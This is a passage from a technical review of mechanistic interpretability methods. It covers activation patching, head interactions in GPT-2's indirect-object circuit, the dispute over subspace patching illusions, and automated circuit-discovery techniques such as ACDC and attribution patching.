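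They examined the three-name corruption in detail, using 1,000 pairs of prompts and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The table shows the average effect of some heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit on the logit difference. Rank 1 is the most helpful head and rank 144 is the most harmful.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
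| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

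Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, 2.575, but the interaction cancels 2.281 of that, leaving a noising effect of only 0.294. A researcher who relied on noising would rank it below several heads that only help to steer it. Head 9.6 would look harmful, because ablating it raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues had seen the same reversal when they removed 9.6 after the other two Name Movers.

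These figures weaken the 2024 guide's claim that redundancy rarely hides a component completely. Heimersheim and Nanda had argued that backups replace only about 70% of a lost contribution, so the remaining 30% is usually visible. The noising effect of head 9.9 is only about 11% of its denoising effect, and for head 9.6 the two effects have opposite signs. The 70% figure came from a different measurement, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a main component can clearly be harder to see than the guide suggested.

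Denoising misses different heads than noising does. The nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads all rank among the top 26 by noising effect, but only head 5.5 does so by denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted prompt, which lacks the repeated name that these heads' mechanism needs. The names in the corrupted prompt probably matter too. A clean S-Inhibition Head carries the signal about which name to avoid, yet its denoising effect is also small. It can redirect the Name Movers, but neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt, so redirecting them barely changes the difference between those two logits. A Name Mover's clean output, by contrast, already contains "Mary".

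Denoising therefore gives high ranks to the heads that write the answer, and noising gives high ranks to the heads that guide them. The denoising effect also varied a lot across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than the size of its average.

### Interactions between groups

The interaction in the table compares one head with everything else in the model, so it doesn't show which other heads are responsible. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much one head's noising effect changes once another head has already been ablated. They call this change the cross-interaction. It is the same whichever head comes first, and it completes the sum for ablating both:

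effect of ablating A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

A and B can also be groups of heads. Ablating the whole indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating every head in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The same pattern appeared in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. It occurs because ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated. The cross-interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.52.

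If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, a drop of 4.75 would give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to removing a circuit can therefore come from the remaining heads running without their normal inputs. Ablating everything outside the circuit also lowered the logit difference three times as much here as in Wang and colleagues' test, where it fell by 0.46. The two experiments used different replacement values, which may explain some of this discrepancy.

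Cross-interactions also make the backup heads easier to understand. Ablating all three Name Movers increased the noising effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers hardly responded, even though their negative interactions might have suggested redundancy, so the sign of a head's interaction is not enough to identify a backup.

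Negative Name Mover 10.7, which is not a backup head, had the largest reported response to ablating the Name Movers. Its noising effect is −1.25 with the Name Movers in place and +0.27 after they are ablated, a change of 1.52. Because the cross-interaction is symmetric, the Name Movers' joint effect must also grow by 1.52 when 10.7 is ablated. The Name Movers therefore look unimportant under noising in large part because removing them also removes a harmful response to them, not just because other heads compensate.

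A positive interaction can be equally ambiguous. Induction Heads and Negative Name Movers both interact positively with the S-Inhibition Heads, but they relate to them in opposite ways. Ablating an S-Inhibition Head makes an Induction Head matter less, because the Induction Head's signal loses part of its route to the output, but it makes a Negative Name Mover less harmful. For example, ablating S-Inhibition Head 8.6 reduces the harm done by Negative Name Mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. An AND gate describes the first relationship but not the second, so Chen and colleagues' three gates may be too few for circuits with harmful heads.

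The greater-than task provided an example of the kind of overlapping causes that concerned Mueller. In GPT-2 small, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, but the overlap is far from complete, since ablating either one alone still has a clear effect.

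Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interactions as information about the model rather than try to eliminate them. Accounting for all of them would require a search over combinations of components, which is not feasible in a large model. Their interpretation of the signs also relied on the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified in the indirect-object circuit. In a model without such an analysis, a large interaction would indicate that a component's effect depends on context, but not why.

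### Small changes and hidden heads

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts push the model apart. Let m be the change in the component's output between the prompts, b the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H the average curvature of the logit difference between the corrupted and clean states. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that:

interaction = mᵀHb

|interaction| ≤ |m| × |b| × maximum curvature

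If the logit difference responds linearly to the two changes, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, the interaction shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller, because it depends on their product. Suppose, for example, that m and b are single numbers and the logit difference is m + b + 0.5mb. When both changes are 2, the noising effect is 4 and the interaction is 2, half as large. When both are 0.2, the noising effect is 0.22 and the interaction is 0.02, about 9% as large.

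This helps explain the near-additivity that surprised Vig and colleagues in 2020, since their no-interaction condition means the interaction is zero. Their prompts for attention heads differed in a single pronoun and usually had small total effects, so the model may have stayed in a region where its response was nearly linear. If so, the result depended on those prompts as much as on GPT-2. Changing only one word doesn't guarantee a small interaction, however, because it can alter many activations and reverse the answer.

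Small or closely matched changes also have a drawback. With symmetric token replacement, the interactions in the indirect-object task almost disappeared and the two directions gave largely the same results. But all four Induction heads then fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with the three-name corruption. When both prompts contain a repeated name, a head that helps detect repetition can behave similarly on both, so patching it changes little in either direction.

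The result depends on the exact replacement. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 with token replacement by changing only the second "John" to "Mary", which also changes where the repeated name first appears. Noising and denoising can both miss a head whose activation hardly differs between the two prompts, so agreement between them can't show that a list of components is complete.

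## The dispute over patching subspaces

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole heads and layers, as most researchers had done since 2020. But one activation can carry several pieces of information. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, send both a name signal and a position signal. From 2023, researchers tried to isolate such signals by replacing only the part of an activation that lies along one direction or within a subspace of several directions. These patches revealed structure that neuron-by-neuron patching had missed, but they started a dispute about whether a successful patch shows how the model normally works.

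### Learning which direction to patch

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network to show why single neurons can be the wrong unit to patch. The network checks whether two inputs are both 1. It rotates the pair by 20° to get the values of its two hidden neurons, adds those values, and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

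Copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It should have changed to "true" if that neuron stored the first input. The network keeps the two inputs separate along directions rotated 20° from the neuron axes. Rotating the hidden values back recovers the inputs, and copying the first rotated coordinate changes the answer to "true".

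Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation, since nobody knows it in advance in a real network. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might follow, then chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each of its variables. For many pairs of inputs, DAS rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches that produce the predicted output.

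On a small network that compares two pairs of objects, DAS reached 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. DAS also reached 100% with BERT on the noun-entailment task from 2020, where the earlier swaps had matched the algorithm only on small subsets of examples. Both 100% scores were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

Even with a perfect score, it was unclear what BERT represented. A second rotation split the supposed entailment variable into two parts that encoded the two nouns, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so BERT had apparently stored both words rather than the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on networks with random weights. It failed in small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. This suggests that in a wide layer, the search can find directions that control the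 output even when the network is untrained.

### How a patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that something similar happens in trained language models. Let b be the activation in the run that the researcher patches, a the activation from the other run, and v a direction of length 1. The patch gives:

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

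The patch can change the output only if v takes different values on the two prompts and later layers respond to changes along v. These two properties can come from two unrelated directions that v combines. One is causally disconnected, which means it varies with the input but later layers don't respond to it. The other is dormant, which means it could change the output but has about the same value on both prompts.

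Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output equals the second. The first number varies between prompts, and the second is always 0. A researcher patches from a = (−1, 0) into b = (1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a is −0.71 and v·b is 0.71, so the patch adds −1.41v = (−1, −1) to b.

| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
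| The first number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the last patch has an effect. The prompts differ in a number that the model does not use, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the number that determines the output. The effect is strongest when v mixes the two directions equally, as it does here.

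### The illusion in GPT-2

To look for this effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the indirect-object circuit's position signal in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it played no significant part in the circuit. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, which its output matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. For comparison, the team also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

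They swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, and tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. Removing more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Location | What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
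|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer 8 | Learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer 8 | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model instead of hurting it. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the part of the direction that does not influence the queries of the three Name Movers. That part can still influence other later components, because no direction in the residual stream is invisible to all of them.

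Two further experiments support this interpretation of the MLP result. The team first used a 100-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction, and the effect fell from 62% to 17% when they separated the unread parts from the rest. They also trained a direction in an MLP layer with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This direction had a stronger effect than the original one, so the effect seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer learned.

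The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, the team learned a direction in an MLP layer to patch so that the model would give one subject's answer for the other, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. These patches often worked, but they failed when the team patched the whole MLP activation or removed the component of the direction that does not affect the layer's output.

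They then connected the result to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts. An intervention along one direction closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35, but its rewrite scores fell below 0.001 when they removed the unread part of that direction. This offers a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues had found, since an edit can succeed by activating a dormant route through a layer that never stored the fact.

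Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They suggest several checks:

- Remove the unread part of the direction and patch again.
- Patch the whole component for comparison.
- Measure how much the unread part and the remainder each vary between prompts.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.
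- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

They applied the last check to their residual-stream direction. Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote to it differently for the two name orders. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

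*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites the residual-stream advice to defend its own patching results. Its second safeguard is to choose subspaces that share little information with one another, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics and agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but they reject the word "illusion" and call the effect "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". A network's activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and nothing in training prevents this. A direction that faithfully describes how a network stores a variable can therefore have a large component that later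 layers ignore, so finding such a direction does not indicate an error.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. Its hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit seems to carry the signal. But patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along an equal mix of the first two units gives hidden values of 3, 2 and 1, and the output is still 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that the third unit also has a component that doesn't affect the output, and that without it the patched output would be only 1.8. The test for illusions would therefore reject the third unit, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

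A patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, but the figure of 1.8 comes from shortening the direction without rescaling it. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. The supposedly illusory mix also passes, so the test still can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, and that these parts have different functions.

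Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find any structure, since DAS had reached about 85% in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. They object to the logit measure because the logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

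In that example, the model gives one name only a slightly higher probability than the other. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of about 3.3 on the test prompts, and removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the odds in favor of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one layer at one position, even though it rarely changes the answer.

Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model recalls facts, and it would probably fail on new ones. Researchers normally train DAS on many examples and test it on others, so the experiment is poor evidence about typical uses of the method. The objection weakens the comparison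 with ROME less, because ROME also inserts one fact at a time.

Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, and their results agreed with the original ones. They found an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer. They also found 48% for the combined output of the attention heads in layer 8 but 0% for each head alone, which suggests that the position signal is spread over several heads.

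#### Facts and words

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Both found the position signal in the residual stream, and both think the MLP layer contributes little to it. They disagree about how to interpret a patch in that layer that changes the logits but not the answer, and about whether the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule out cancellation but consider it unlikely, because random weights give the same result and because it would have to occur in every MLP layer along the route.

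The rest of the dispute is about what an explanation should explain. The MLP direction is a discovery if the aim is to find places from which a researcher can control the output, but the patch is misleading as a description of what the model does on ordinary inputs, because it relies on a route that is almost inactive on those inputs. Wu and colleagues give no test for a true illusion. By their standards, an explanation fails if its interchange accuracy is low, it doesn't generalise to new examples, or the algorithm it supports is trivial. They would treat a well-supported case of the MLP effect as evidence of hidden causal structure.

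The two sides were closer to agreement in the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR. Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS and write the reply, was now a co-author, and the abstract attributed the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

### States the model never produces

In the two-number example, the patch created the activation (0, −1), although the second number is 0 on every real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study activations that no real input produces in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The 2023 audit had found signs of such activations when noise corrupted the embeddings, but patches that use only natural activations can create them too. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1),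 which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this.

The team tested three methods of altering activations in language models: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features), and DAS. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

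Such a difference is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. If h is the activation, W is the next weight matrix, and d is a change for which Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh. The difference is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. But whether it matters depends on the claim, since a change that leaves a layer's final output intact may still distort a conclusion about individual neurons inside the layer. By this standard, the disconnected direction in the MLP layer is harmless when patched alone but becomes harmful when a patch combines it with a dormant direction.

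Grant and colleagues describe two ways a patch can mislead, and one is by activating a hidden pathway. Their example is a small classifier with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. Adding the difference between the class averages moves both natural class B states into class A, but one gets there only through the third unit, while the other uses the first unit, as some class A inputs do. A researcher who counted only the changed answers would not distinguish the two cases.

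The second danger is a change that appears only in some contexts. An extended version of the network normally gives a third answer, C, only when a context value is above 1.25. After the patch that activates the hidden unit, it gives C whenever the value is above 0.75. If researchers tested only low context values, the network would give the expected answer every time and they would miss the change.

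Their proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS training objective. For each patch, the researcher averages natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the patch should produce. The new term penalises patched activations that are far from this average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

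On synthetic data with ten classes, the team trained with a version of this term alone. This reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in how well the directions transferred.

The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't exclude them, and it also discourages harmless differences. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmless differences from those that activate hidden pathways, and they tested the penalty's effect on transfer only in synthetic settings. They advise researchers to report any divergence that later layers could respond to, and to repeat patches in varied contexts.

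The size of the change to an activation also doesn't reliably show whether a patch has opened a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned patch can open one while altering the activation no more than whole-state patching does. In the two-number example, patching along v moves the activation by 1.41, while replacing the whole activation moves it by 2.

*Whose Effect Is It?* also compares the learned directions in GPT-2 small with whole-state patches at the same sites. The residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference and the whole-state patch removed 123.6%, so even the direction that passed the other checks had a larger effect than patching in the complete natural activation.

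## Automated circuit search and tests of circuit scores

By early 2023, researchers had traced several circuits in small language models by hand, deciding after each patching experiment which component to examine next. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections between its components, too many to check this way. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the work into three stages: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a metric; choosing which parts of the model to treat as units; and patching until only the necessary connections remain. They automated the last stage. Other researchers soon developed searches that needed thousands of times less computation because they estimated the effect of each patch instead of running it.

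Once a program could produce a circuit in minutes, the hard part was checking whether it was right. Researchers compared these circuits with ones found by hand or measured their faithfulness, but both tests had serious weaknesses.

### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, plus the input and output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads from it. To remove an edge, the algorithm gives the later node the value that the earlier node has on a corrupted prompt. The search works backwards from the output:

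1. Start with the full graph G and a copy of it, H. Choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the node nearest the output and temporarily remove one of its incoming edges from H.
3. Run H on the clean prompts and compute the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of H.
4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

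An edge therefore goes if:

KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.06 and the divergence is currently 0.02. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.05, an increase of 0.03, so the search discards that edge. Removing the next raises it to 0.13, an increase of 0.08, so the search keeps that one. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total. A hundred removals that each added 0.05 would all be allowed, and would bring the divergence to about 5.

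On the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template, with three unrelated names in the corrupted versions. With τ at 0.0575, ACDC took 8 minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 Wang and colleagues had found. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand.

The nine heads did not include the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and found these heads, but it also kept several heads that the original study had not reported. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it missed the Negative Name Movers at every threshold.

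ACDC also mishandles OR gates. In a toy model with two interchangeable heads, it removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other.

#### How well it recovered known circuits

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and measured how well it separated the edges of a circuit found by hand from all other edges. The score is the area under a curve of true positives against false positives, and it reaches 1 if some threshold recovers every edge in the known circuit and no others.

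| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

The same algorithm could score well or poorly on the same task, depending on the metric and the replacement value. One problem with the task metrics is that a search can raise them well above the full model's value. On the indirect-object task, some reduced graphs had a logit difference above 15, while the full model's was 4.11. KL divergence penalises a circuit for outperforming the model as well as for underperforming it.

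The researchers also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler called Tracr had generated, each to implement a known program. With corrupted values, ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 on these models. With zeros, it scored a perfect 1 on both, although zeros had given worse results than corrupted values on all three language tasks.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" acknowledges that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. On the docstring task, the full model has an average logit difference of 0.48, but the 37-edge circuit reconstructed from Heimersheim and Janiak's description has −1.6, so on its own it tends to give a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembled it and had a logit difference of −1.7. A lower threshold gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58,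 which is much closer to the full model's behaviour, but this circuit was less like the hand-found one.

### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Nanda had proposed attribution patching as a way to estimate every patch at once. It assumes that the metric M responds linearly to a small change in an activation a. For denoising, the estimate is:

effect ≈ (a on the clean prompt − a on the corrupted prompt) · ∂M/∂a

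The gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the corrupted run and measures how fast the metric changes as the activation changes. A forward pass on each prompt supplies all the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Nanda estimated that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, making it 30,000 times faster. The speedup matters even more for neurons. *AtP\** calculates that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

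Attribution patching resembles an earlier gradient score that Michel and colleagues used in 2019 to prune attention heads. Conmy and colleagues point out that if switching a head off inserts the corrupted value instead of zero, this score becomes the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge by the absolute size of its estimated noising effect and keeps the top k. EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks and needs far less compute. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, although the paper describes the growth in compute as exponential.

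The result is odd, because EAP only approximates the kind of patch that ACDC performs exactly. On the docstring task, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that they were about twice as large as they should have been. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that improved the match on the docstring task.

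EAP also can't use the KL divergence in its usual form. The divergence between the model and an unpatched copy of itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient at that point is zero for every edge.

#### Where the linear estimate fails

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads and for most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A patch to the residual stream is a large change, and the model's rescaling step is strongly nonlinear for large changes. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and there is no reason to expect the space between two tokens' embeddings to be smooth.

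Attribution patching can also be inaccurate for a small patch if the activation feeds into a function that is nearly flat at the starting point. Suppose a head's attention weight on a name depends on a score x through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and patching the query moves the score from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.9933 to 0.0067, a change of −0.987. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0066, so attribution patching's linear estimate is −10 × 0.0066, or −0.066, which makes the query look unimportant.

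Nanda regarded such false negatives as more serious than overestimates, because researchers can catch an overestimate with an exact patch but are unlikely to check a component that seems to have no effect.

### Corrections to the estimate

*AtP\** identified two kinds of false negative and proposed a remedy for each. To handle flat attention functions, the method recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. In the example above, this gives the correct change of −0.987 in the weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

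The other false negatives come from cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 on the output and an effect of −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, making it −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1. To make such cancellation less likely, the method repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

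The team tested both changes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, and compared attribution patching with several other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of components. Plain attribution patching beat the other shortcuts, and the two changes improved it further. Recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking gradients found a few important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed, but it required an extra backward pass per layer. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

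No correction guarantees that the ranking includes every important component, so the paper also offers a check. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components, patches random subsets of the others, and uses the results to set a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

#### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected EAP with integrated gradients, an established technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts instead of only at the clean one. Let z and z′ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of an edge is:

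score = (e on the corrupted prompt − e on the clean prompt) · average gradient

The average covers m runs of the model, with input embeddings z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. If the attention score in the earlier example moved in equal steps between the prompts, the five slopes would average 0.098 and the estimate would be −0.980, almost exactly right. The gradient of the KL divergence is also no longer zero, because four of the five inputs differ from the clean prompt.

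In a comparison of circuits with 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching (EAP) on every task. The largest difference was on subject-verb agreement, where EAP circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

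Better estimates of single patches do not fully explain EAP-IG's improvement over EAP. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. But it agreed better on the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes matter most. Averaging just the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

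#### A second-order correction

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. If δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to it, then:

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term measures how much the slope changes along the patch, and a researcher can compute it without the full matrix H by running one extra backward pass. Dividing ½|δᵀHδ| by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

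One correction isn't always enough. In the attention example, it changes the estimate from −0.066 to −0.394, but the true value is −0.987. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the error in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate in the example is −0.994.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the function right after the patched activation. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature alone gave errors above 750%. This limits how much the attention fix in *AtP\** can help, since it computes one step exactly and approximates the rest linearly.

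The five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. On the hardest of the smaller tests, it was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the compute. Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with poor reliability scores.

All these corrections are meant to estimate the effect of patching one component by itself, so they leave out interactions between components. Even a perfect estimate would be as ambiguous as the exact patch. Hanna and colleagues had already found that closer agreement with exact patching does not necessarily produce a better circuit. On a task about word categories, such as diamonds being gems, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while exact patching scores did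 not. They warn that this circuit may be faithful because it leaves out heads that harm the model's performance.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how many edges it shared with hand-found circuits, as Conmy and colleagues had done for ACDC. Hanna and colleagues showed that measuring overlap can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

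A circuit can include nearly all the right heads and still fail if it lacks one essential edge. The edge from the input to the first MLP layer is often essential, but an overlap score counts it as only one edge among hundreds.

They also asked whether overlap between circuits shows that a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit found with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on the prompts of the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness was 0.86, so overlap seems to be a good guide to whether two tasks share a mechanism.

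Most of that correlation comes from the extremes, though. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits succeed. Between those extremes, overlap predicts little. For example, the circuit for word categories and the one for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The word-category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on word categories. No symmetric measure of overlap could have predicted both results. The word-category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

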